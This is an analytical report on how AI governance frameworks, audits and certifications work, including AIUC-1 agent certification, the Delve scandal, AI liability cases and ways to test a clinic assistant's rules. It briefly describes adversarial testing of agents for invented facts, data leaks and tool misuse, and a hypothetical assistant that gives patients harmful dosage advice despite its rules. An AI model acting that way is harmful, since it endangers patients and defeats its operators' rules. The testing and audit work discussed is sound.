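Large American businesses usually ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which only a certified public accountant can issue. As Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains, the accountant examines the supplier's controls over customer data and gives an opinion on whether they are suitably designed and operate effectively. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report also covers how they worked over a period of months. The supplier describes its own system and lists its controls, often with a consultant's help, but the accountant is supposed to design the tests and reach the conclusions.

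Suppose the clinic lists the control "only the manager and her deputy can change the system prompt". The accountant would check the access settings and a sample of changes from the past three months. If only those two made changes, the control worked, even if the assistant told patients to double their tablets throughout that period. SOC 2's optional processing integrity category comes closest to covering the assistant's answers, because it concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. But even there the accountant tests the clinic's controls. If the clinic has promised that a nurse reads 50 transcripts a week, the accountant checks that she read them but does not assess the assistant's replies.

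An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation's AI management system meets the standard. An auditor checks that the clinic has an AI policy, has assigned responsibilities, has assessed the risks and the effects on patients, and reviews all this regularly. The standard requires the clinic to monitor its system but lets it choose what to measure and what results to accept, so neither document is a measure of a model's answers. Schellman, an audit firm, reports that the software company UiPath already had ISO/IEC 42001 certification when it sought separate assurance about how its agents behave. Schellman sells both kinds of audit and profits when a client wants the second, but its account is consistent with the scope of the standard.

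UiPath chose AIUC-1, a standard that involves testing. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025, with $15 million from investors, to sell insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. According to Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard has more than 50 controls and is marketed as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that contributes to the standard, says that AIUC first helps the applicant fill gaps in its policies and software. AIUC then attacks the agent with realistic scenarios to see whether it invents facts, leaks data or misuses its tools, and a full audit follows. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows that a separate firm can do the policy and process part of the audit. Certified companies repeat the attacks every quarter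 and review the controls every year.

A clinic could learn from such attacks whether its assistant gives dosage advice to a persistent patient. It would learn less about how the assistant will behave the following month, since the manager can rewrite the prompt the day after the test. AIUC also has conflicting incentives. It helps applicants prepare and earns money from certification, which gives it a reason to pass them, but it loses money if an agent it insures does harm. The professional body for American accountants is now piloting an AI certification with AIUC, and the full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

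### The vendors' best case

Vendors have a good argument for records. Nobody can manage the behaviour of an AI system without knowing that it exists, who is responsible for it and what it did. In a hospital with 40 departments, an inventory may be the first document to show that three of them run untested chatbots. If each chatbot has a named owner, that person can act on a complaint and use logs to check whether the action helped. An AI practice leader at Schellman accordingly recommends ISO/IEC 42001 and technical testing as complements. The research on corporate programmes gives the argument some support, since putting a person in charge had the best results of any feature.

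Software also makes honest audits cheaper. The Journal of Accountancy article mostly warns about vendors, but the accountants in it welcome tools that collect evidence directly from a client's systems, so that no one has to handle dozens of screenshots. Vendors add that lower costs let smaller companies afford an examination.

The argument justifies keeping records that somebody uses. It is strongest for the hospital, which may have lost track of its chatbots. It is weak for a clinic with one assistant and one manager, because the manager already knows that the assistant exists and that she is responsible for it. The argument also depends on the records being true.

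### The Delve affair

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of putting fabricated information in its clients' records. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded the company in 2023 after leaving MIT, and investors later valued it at $300 million. Its software is meant to get companies through SOC 2 and similar examinations in days. Delve sold templates, evidence collection and help obtaining a report, the same kinds of product that AI governance vendors sell, though it is not strictly one of them.

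In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred clients, claiming that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been publicly accessible and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik told clients that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, and that the fraud claims were false. Some clients then compared notes, and one published the results in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026).

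DeepDelver's textual evidence comes from 494 SOC 2 reports that the spreadsheet linked to. One sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and an ungrammatical sentence about "an organization-wide Information Security Policies" appeared in 492. Later accounts sometimes overstate this overlap. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, writes that the investigation found 493 nearly identical reports, but 493 is the number of reports that share a sentence. DeepDelver also alleges that the reports came from one template, apart from each client's signature, short description, network diagram and staff chart. The blogger Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, relays a similar count in which 321 of 322 web pages where clients advertise their security listed the same controls.

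The more serious allegation is that some draft reports contained the auditors' test results and final verdict before the client had described its systems. All 259 Type II reports stated that one control could not be tested because "there no security incidents reported during the engagement", with the same word missing each time. All 259 also stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles.

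Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that overlap is normal because companies adopt standard sets of controls and Delve uses templates that auditors provide. This reasonably explains identical controls, but not identical findings about events. If each client independently had a 99% chance of getting through the period without a significant change in staff or roles, which is a high estimate for start-ups, the chance that all 259 did so would be about 7%. At 90% each, it would be about one in 700 billion.

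These were drafts, however, and Delve's main defence is that it does not issue reports. Delve says the client edits a draft, licensed auditors then test the controls independently, and only the auditors issue the final report. If the auditors replaced the ready-made findings with their own, the drafts were poor practice but not fraud. DeepDelver alleges that audit firms signed the template unchanged. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would largely settle the dispute.

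| Claim | Delve's position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders obtained a spreadsheet linked to clients' draft reports | Agrees; blames first human error, then an attacker | Established |
| Drafts for different clients share much of their text | Normal for standard controls | Largely undisputed, but the two sides disagree on what it means |
| The drafts contained auditors' conclusions before any testing | Auditors test independently and issue the final reports | Alleged |
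| Clients received false evidence, such as minutes of meetings that never took place | These were templates for clients to edit | Delve admits supplying pre-filled minutes and denies that they were evidence |
| The audit firms approved reports without real checks | They are independent and accredited | Alleged |

Delve's tone changed within weeks. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised and admitted that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve stopped all automation that touched audits, removed some audit firms from its network, and offered clients free repeat audits and penetration tests (attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses). Kaushik also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences, copied its internal data and used it in a smear campaign. The spreadsheet could still be genuine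 even if it was stolen, and Kaushik describes it as Delve's own. The remedies don't prove the allegations against Delve, since a company with honest auditors might also offer new audits to keep frightened clients.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory (The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down (Hills, *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*). Kocalar called the departure "parting ways". The business magazine Inc. reports that three of Delve's better-known clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms. On 21 May 2026 Chio, who runs a company that assesses vendors' risks, still described the allegations as unproven.

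The most useful part of DeepDelver's post may be what the writer admits about their own company, which adopted policies it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. When customers sent security questionnaires, Delve's software answered about 70% of the questions, partly from those policies, and the answers described penetration tests and backup drills that had never happened. "We kept our mouths shut", the writer says. Many customers never opened the report, but others asked for proof, and the company lost several deals. If this account is accurate, false assurance could pass from a template to a policy to a customer without a dishonest auditor, and at each step somebody found it convenient not to check.

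A doubtful report doesn't show that a company's security is bad. Scape, another Delve client, maintains in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and work independently of Delve, and that the open question is whether anyone verified them. In *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), security advisers at IANS suggest that any company can check its own controls with little effort by picking five to ten at random and looking for current evidence behind each.

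### accessiBe and the promise of automatic compliance

A product that works directly on the system can also fall short. accessiBe sells accessWidget, code that a business adds to its website to make it usable by people with disabilities, for instance by letting a blind visitor's screen reader describe images. The company advertised that its AI could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual technical standard.

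In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that this was false. According to its complaint, accessWidget failed to make basic parts of some websites accessible, including menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid reviews and articles as independent opinions. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million. In April 2025 the FTC approved a final order that bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website compliant.

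The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. They concerned what accessiBe promised, and a widget that repairs half of a site's faults could still be worth buying from a vendor that described it honestly. Anyone with a screen reader could have tested the promise on a single page. A clinic can similarly test a "safety layer" for its assistant by sending it a few hundred awkward messages before paying, but it can't test a management system certificate this way.

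### Audits that measure the wrong thing, or never appear

Even a test of the AI's output can use an unsuitable measure. In *Risky Analysis* (2023), the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reviewed 18 AI governance tools, mainly guides, frameworks and software from governments and international bodies. More than 38% mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three measures that the group considered faulty or unsuitable. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's decision, and researchers have shown that both can give misleading results.

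The third was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law that treats hiring as suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer accepts 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the limit. The World Privacy Forum objected to tools that apply the rule in other countries and for other uses, where nobody has shown that 80% is a sensible limit. The Forum's headline figure is harsh, since it counts tools that only mention one of the measures along with tools that rely on one. Still, governments had published these tools as examples of good practice.

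New York City's law on hiring algorithms, Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, centres on a similar ratio. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor calculate the selection ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish a summary. This audit measures what the algorithm produces, which neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 requires. But it doesn't examine whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

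Most employers seem to have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law.

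That discretion also skews which reports are published. Suppose 100 employers privately calculate their ratios and half get unfavorable results. Those 50 have a reason to conclude that a human makes the decision and that the law therefore doesn't apply. If most do, readers will see mostly good ratios, even though every published figure is correct.

Enforcement did little to counter this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that auditors had found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance with the law among 32 companies. City officials had reviewed the same companies and found one.

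### Why the person who pays matters

In New York the employer or its software vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and SOC 2 works the same way. This can give auditors a financial reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $2,000 a year from each client and normally keeps a client for five years. If half of the clients that fail an audit leave, failing one costs the firm $5,000 on average. If regulators catch one in 100 cases of passing a client that should have failed, and the firm then loses $200,000, the expected cost of passing such a client is only $2,000, so the firm does better to be lenient. If regulators caught one case in 20, the expected cost would be $10,000 and the firm would do better to be strict.

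The market can become lenient even if no auditor gives in to this temptation. Honest auditors differ in how much evidence they require, and clients who need a report quickly will choose the ones who require the least. The accountants in the Journal of Accountancy article worry about vendors that steer clients to a few small audit firms and promise that those firms will work quickly. One accountant says the resulting reports are recognisable because "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". His firm competes with these arrangements, so he has an interest in criticising them.

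The best evidence that payment matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement at 473 plants. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed several things together:

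- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund;
- they sent engineers to repeat some of the auditor's measurements soon afterwards;
- in the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a mixture of soot and dust. The repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests that some were invented.

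Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked in both groups during the trial, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, where their incentives were different. Better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement.

The plants also polluted less, although nobody had installed filters for them or changed the legal limit. Their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the plants under the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The drop is modest; if emissions followed a bell curve, it would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

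The trial tested the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements, or how much a central fund would achieve without either. The auditors' reports also went to a regulator that could fine or close a plant. An accurate report about an AI assistant may change nothing if it goes to a customer who doesn't read it.

With those reservations, an AI audit is well suited to the Gujarat design. A second tester can send an assistant the same thousand messages the following week, which is easier than retesting a chimney's emissions. If the results differ by more than chance or a known change to the assistant could explain, that suggests the first tester was careless or lenient. SOC 2 is harder to check this way, because a second accountant can't go back and watch last spring's controls operate. The free repeat audits that Delve offered lack the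 design's most important feature, because if Delve pays for them, a company that badly needs a good result is paying the auditor. A hospital that wants to know whether a vendor's assistant is safe would do better to choose the tester and pay for the test itself.

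## Who is liable when a framework fails

Suppose the clinic bought a certified safety framework for its appointment assistant, and the assistant still told a patient with a painful knee to take two more tablets. She took them, spent a week in hospital and now claims $300,000. A written framework seldom protects a clinic from such a claim, but the contracts that come with it can determine which business ultimately pays, and a few statutes give companies some legal credit for having a framework.

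### One bad answer and five parties

The patient will probably sue the clinic first, because the clinic offered her the assistant. In most common-law countries she would have to show that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. The framework matters mainly to the second point, because the clinic can produce its rules as evidence of care, and the patient can reply that nobody checked whether the assistant followed them.

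| Party | Likely position | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It supplied a general model, and the clinic chose to use it with patients | It may have known about this kind of error |
| Framework vendor | It sold a set of rules, not perfect answers | Its advertising may have promised more than its contract |
| Clinic | It bought a reputable framework | It could read the transcripts and switch the assistant off |
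| Employee who wrote the prompt | She wrote what the manager asked for | She is the easiest person to blame |
| Patient | She trusted the clinic's website | A court may reduce her damages if she ignored a clear warning |

The employee is unlikely to pay damages, since employers are normally liable for mistakes their staff make at work. She could still lose her job, which would put her in the moral crumple zone that Elish described.

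In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline came close to arguing that its chatbot was itself liable. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. It told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, but it also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

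Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and found no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

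The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It doesn't bind other courts, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it didn't produce. A clinic that brought test results and a clear disclaimer would have a better case, although the judge might still ask why a patient should need a pharmacist to check the clinic's own assistant.

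### What the contract does with the loss

If the clinic pays the patient, it may try to recover the money from the framework vendor. Its chances depend largely on three kinds of clause in their contract. A warranty is a promise about the product, and a vendor may disclaim any promise that the assistant's answers will be accurate. A liability cap limits what the vendor owes if it breaks the contract. An indemnity obliges one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other.

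Suppose the clinic pays the vendor $12,000 a year and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. Even if the clinic proves the vendor broke a promise, it will recover at most 4% of the $300,000. If the vendor promised only to supply a set of rules and did so, the clinic may recover nothing. The patient never agreed to the cap, so it normally doesn't limit what she can claim from the vendor. But if the clinic has agreed to indemnify the vendor against claims that arise from the clinic's use of the product, the clinic will have to reimburse whatever the vendor pays her.

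A cap can be reasonable, because the clinic controls much of the risk and the vendor's fee is small. But it also reduces the vendor's incentive to improve the framework. If one customer in 100 has a $300,000 accident each year and the vendor bears the full loss, it loses an average of $3,000 per customer. With the cap, it loses $120. An improvement that halves the number of accidents would then save the vendor $60 per customer instead of $1,500.

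A buyer can therefore learn something about a vendor's evidence by asking what a higher liability cap would cost. A vendor with good evidence that its framework prevents accidents should be willing to raise the cap for a modest fee.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that its screening software kept him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him, according to *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026). Discrimination law mainly targets employers, so his case depends on whether a vendor can also be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

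Workday has since lost further rulings, though none of them decided whether it discriminated. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed people to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because the company is based there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to reject wider groups that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

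Workday has a fair point about evidence when it says there is no sign that its AI scored most of the 15,000 applicants, since an applicant the software never scored has no complaint against it. The company also argues that applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because people join such a lawsuit after employers turn them down, so their accounts would look alike even if the software had doubled the rate of rejection. A useful comparison would include the applicants who got the jobs.

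If Workday's main argument succeeds, applicants could still sue employers, but they might have to sue them one at a time, without knowing which employers used the software. Workday would avoid most of its potential liability without showing that its product was fair.

### What Texas gives credit for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes a voluntary guide to managing the risks of AI, the AI Risk Management Framework. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, mentions the version for generative AI in one of its defences. Following the guide isn't enough by itself. A company avoids liability under this defence if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

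- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes there was a violation;
- testing, including deliberate attacks on the system;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, provided that the company substantially complies with the NIST guide or another recognised framework.

The framework therefore matters only for the last route. A company that finds the violation by testing doesn't need one, and even an excellent framework gives no protection under this defence unless the company finds the violation. The defence itself doesn't require the company to report or correct what it found. "Substantially complies" is also hard to judge because the NIST guide has no pass mark, and a company would probably use documents to try to prove that it complies.

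The defence could help the clinic in one respect. Texas requires health-care providers to tell patients about AI used in their care, normally by the date the service begins. Suppose the clinic relies on its assistant to tell them, and a test of 1,000 real conversations finds 30 in which it didn't. If each failure counted as a separate curable violation, and the clinic didn't correct them, the penalties would total $300,000 to $360,000. The clinic would have a defence because it found the failures by testing, which gives it a good reason to test.

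The defence would not apply to a claim by the patient who took too many tablets, because it is available only when the state attorney general sues under the act. Most of the act's prohibitions cover intentional conduct, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm. An accidental error about doses falls outside them, so her claim would rest on ordinary negligence law.

### Colorado's reversal

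Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination. It also offered a defence to companies that found and corrected violations while complying with a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The state never enforced the act. *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaces it and contains no such defence. Under the new law, complying with its requirements doesn't excuse a breach of any other law.

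The new act concerns software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether to hire or insure them. Companies must tell people that they use it, explain unfavourable decisions within 30 days, and offer "meaningful human review" where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, relevant evidence and the authority to override the decision, so a nurse who can only click "approve" would not qualify. The reviewer also must not simply accept the software's output. But the act mostly exempts health-care providers in Colorado and doesn't treat routine scheduling as an important decision, so most of these duties would not apply to the clinic's assistant.

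One exemption does depend partly on having a written policy. The act doesn't cover a chatbot that answers questions or makes recommendations if nobody intends, markets or configures it for important decisions, and if an acceptable use policy forbids such use. The policy meets the second condition even if users ignore it.

The act also limits how far companies can pass liability to each other. In a discrimination case under state law, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer, the business that uses the software. If an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the employer 70% at fault, the developer's share is $30,000. The act voids any contract clause that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The ban doesn't extend to other harms, so an indemnity for a dosage error could still stand. Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their AI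 contracts immediately.

Documents still affect liability here, because a developer isn't liable for uses it didn't intend, document, advertise or contract for. This gives vendors a reason to write long lists of forbidden uses. Such a list makes everyone safer if it warns employers about real weaknesses, but it mainly shifts the blame if it forbids what most customers buy the product to do. However, a vendor that advertises software for ranking applicants can't easily disown that use in its manual.

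The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though enforcement may start later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Elon Musk's xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court. The court barred the state attorney general from enforcing that act or its replacement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Until 2030, companies will normally get 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, but the attorney general can deny this period to those that break the law knowingly or repeatedly.

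### Whether the law should reward a framework

Businesses want the law to specify how much compliance is enough. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes this case against Colorado's draft regulations of October 2026 in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026). The state attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replies that the promise isn't binding and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. He asks for at least twelve months after the final rules, and for requirements that match the compliance systems companies already have.

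The Chamber represents the companies that would bear the costs, but its complaint has some merit. A small clinic can't easily tell what a judge will consider reasonable care for a chatbot. If a statute named a framework and protected anyone who followed it, the clinic would know what to do and might adopt useful measures it would otherwise put off.

Legislators risk making compliance with a framework a legal defence before anyone knows whether the framework works. Employers' grievance procedures took decades to become a formal defence, but a statute can give a new AI framework that status immediately. Companies would then have little reason to test the framework, since they would already have legal protection and a test could only reveal that it failed to protect other people.

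California moved away from this with Senate Bill 813. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill as first proposed offered developers of certified systems a "certification shield", a defence against some civil claims. The version that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 makes an audit against a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI (GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026)). Audits remain voluntary, and a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for auditors. The company under audit may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

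| Law | Legal credit | What the credit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | A defence against state penalties | Discovering the violation; a framework only if an internal review finds it |
| Colorado, 2026 act | None for following a framework; an exemption for some chatbots | The chatbot's intended use and a written policy |
| California | A judge may consider an audit | Whatever the audit standard measures |

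Texas comes closest to Krawiec's proposal to reduce penalties only for companies whose programmes had uncovered something useful. It would come closer still if it required those companies to fix what they found. California leaves the judgement to the courts, which is sensible if the two sides present evidence about what the audit measured. If they present only the certificate, a judge will have the same trouble as the judges who inferred fair treatment from the existence of a grievance procedure.

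### Dividing duties and sending inspectors

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. For high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants, the provider must manage risks, test and document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on it, takes on the provider's duties.

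This division makes it harder for either side to leave everything to the other. A provider couldn't escape its own duty to test by arguing, as Workday did, that customers configure its software. But the division doesn't compensate anybody, and for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own compliance. The clinic's booking assistant probably isn't high-risk, although a system that sorted emergency patients would be.

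Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU bodies reached a political agreement on a delay (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

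From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster described this in July 2026 as the first such requirement in any state. The requirement does not cover the clinic, but it may cover the company that trained the clinic's model. A compulsory audit avoids the gap in New York's hiring law, which let employers decide for themselves whether they needed one. Compliance could still be cosmetic if auditors check only that a developer followed its own procedures, or if they depend on the developer for future work.

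### When a rule becomes evidence against its author

A written rule can also weaken its author's legal position. By writing "never advise on doses of medicine", the clinic showed that it had foreseen the danger. Suppose its logs record twelve breaches in six weeks, and the manager responds each time by adding another "never" to the prompt. The injured patient's lawyer can argue that the clinic knew about the danger, knew its remedy didn't work, and could have installed a filter. A clinic that had never thought about doses would also look careless, but it would be harder to show that it knew of the danger.

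Air Canada created a similar record in February 2023, when a representative admitted to Moffatt by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. If the chatbot had given another passenger the same answer that summer, the email would have shown that Air Canada already knew the answer was misleading.

The risk grows when a company advertises the rule. Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026 under its deceptive trade practices law, alleging that the company markets ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail to protect users, including children. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation and seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. OpenAI answered that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and build more safeguards.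 The Florida Attorney General's earlier complaint alleges that OpenAI acted "despite knowing the danger". No court has ruled on these allegations, and the Texas attorney general was running for the Senate when he sued. Still, the lawsuits show how a claim about safeguards can become the basis of a case. The clinic takes the same risk if it advertises a "safety-governed assistant" while its logs record the breaches.

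American evidence law removes part of the incentive to write no rules and keep no logs, because federal courts don't let a claimant prove negligence by pointing to repairs made after the injury. The clinic can install the filter the day after the accident without strengthening this patient's case. Courts can also hold a company's failure to produce evidence against it. When Air Canada offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, the tribunal assumed that the figures wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's. That inference is weaker against a clinic that never had any logs, but such a clinic would also have nothing to show that it took care.

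The clinic is safest if it treats the first few breaches as a test result. If the manager rewords the rule, measures whether breaches fall, and installs a filter if they don't, the same logs become evidence of reasonable care.

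## How to test whether a framework changes behaviour

If breaches fall after the clinic's manager rewords a rule, the cause may instead be that patients asked about doses less often that month, or that the developer updated the model. To test the wording, the manager can send the same messages to versions of the assistant that differ only in their rules, and compare the replies. Sceptics, defenders of prompt-level frameworks and advocates of enforcement should all accept this test, because each group expects a different result.

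### Predicting what each rule will change

The manager should first write down what each rule is supposed to change, specifically enough that a test could show whether it did. "Patients will be safer" is too vague. A testable version is "When a patient asks how many tablets to take, the assistant will give no number and will offer a nurse", which also shows which messages to include in the test.

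A rule counts as followed only if it had a chance to apply. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents obey projects' rules, scores a rule as "inapplicable" if it never applied to the agent's work. Suppose the clinic sends 900 messages about parking and 100 about doses, and the assistant breaks the dosage rule by answering every question about doses with a number. Without the "inapplicable" category, it would still be scored as following the rule in 90% of its replies.

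*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated organisation, sets further conditions for counting a failure against the agent. The agent must have been able to know what was expected and to do it, the check must detect the named behaviour and nothing else, and the record must contain enough evidence to decide whether the agent failed. For example, a handover test is unfair if the test version of the assistant has no nurse to hand over to.

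The manager can use examples to test whether the checks work. *Specification Before Generation* (2026), an experiment on written rules for AI-generated code, paired every task with a weak example that had to trigger the checks and a strong one that had to pass. The clinic's dosage check should catch "take two more of those" and pass the reminder to bring the 400 mg packet. Such examples might have exposed the faults in Yuan's checker, which failed to recognise numbered lists.

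Code can't check every rule. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose "material" conflicts of interest. A program that only looks for the mention of a conflict would certify compliance that nobody had assessed. The clinic's rule on candour is similar, so people or an AI judge have to score it. If neither can do so reliably, the manager can keep the rule as guidance, with no check attached. *TellOnce* (2026), a system that turns developers' corrections into checks, does this when it can't validate a check.

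### Four versions of the assistant

| Version | What the model receives | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | The booking instructions only | What the assistant does anyway |
| Placebo text | The same, plus neutral text as long as the framework | Whether extra text alone changes the replies |
| Framework | The same, plus the rules instead of the placebo | What the content of the rules adds |
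| Framework with external checks | The same as the framework version, with code that inspects the replies and actions | What enforcement adds |

Sceptics expect the framework to do little better than the placebo, at least on the rules that matter most, while defenders expect it to do clearly better. Advocates of enforcement expect the largest improvement in the last version, especially for restraint rules. To find out whether it still needs the written rules once the checks are running, a clinic can add a fifth version with the checks alone.

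The placebo is necessary because a longer prompt usually differs from a shorter one in several ways. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that models' refusals of off-topic requests changed substantially as researchers added paragraphs to the system prompt. Each paragraph added both instructions and length, so either or both could have caused the change.

*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) separated the effect of an instruction's content from the effect of recent text in a small experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a financial agent with an assigned persona. A classifier estimated how likely it was that the model's written reasons came from that persona. The estimate was 66.5% when the model received the persona once, 62.7% when the software also repeated neutral boilerplate at every step, and 87.3% when it repeated the real instructions instead. Recent text alone did not help, so the improvement came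 from the content of the instructions.

A placebo should contain no instructions, because even "be polite" is a rule. Dhuri paired his rules file with a neutral file of almost the same length. The clinic could use a history of its building as the placebo.

The manager should also confirm that the model read the framework. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, tested extra instructions for Claude Code, including "skills". These are guides that the agent sees in a list and may choose to open. In 198 attempts where skills were listed at every turn, the agent never opened them. A tester who didn't check this might have blamed the wording of instructions that the model never read.

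### Running the same cases repeatedly

A language model can answer the same message differently each time. When Giampieri tested one unchanged set of instructions twice on the same tasks, the success rates differed by 3.3 percentage points. The clinic can estimate this variation by running its no-framework version twice. If those two runs differ by three points, a three-point improvement with the framework is weak evidence that the framework helped.

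Repeating each message and averaging the results reduces this noise but cannot eliminate it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with asking each question once, asking it twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so after a few repeats the manager gains more by writing new messages.

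Repeats also don't count as separate cases. If the clinic sends 260 messages three times each, it has 780 replies but only 260 independent situations. Miller shows how large the mistake can be. On a reading test in which many questions share a passage, accounting for this tripled the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance.

### Scoring the replies

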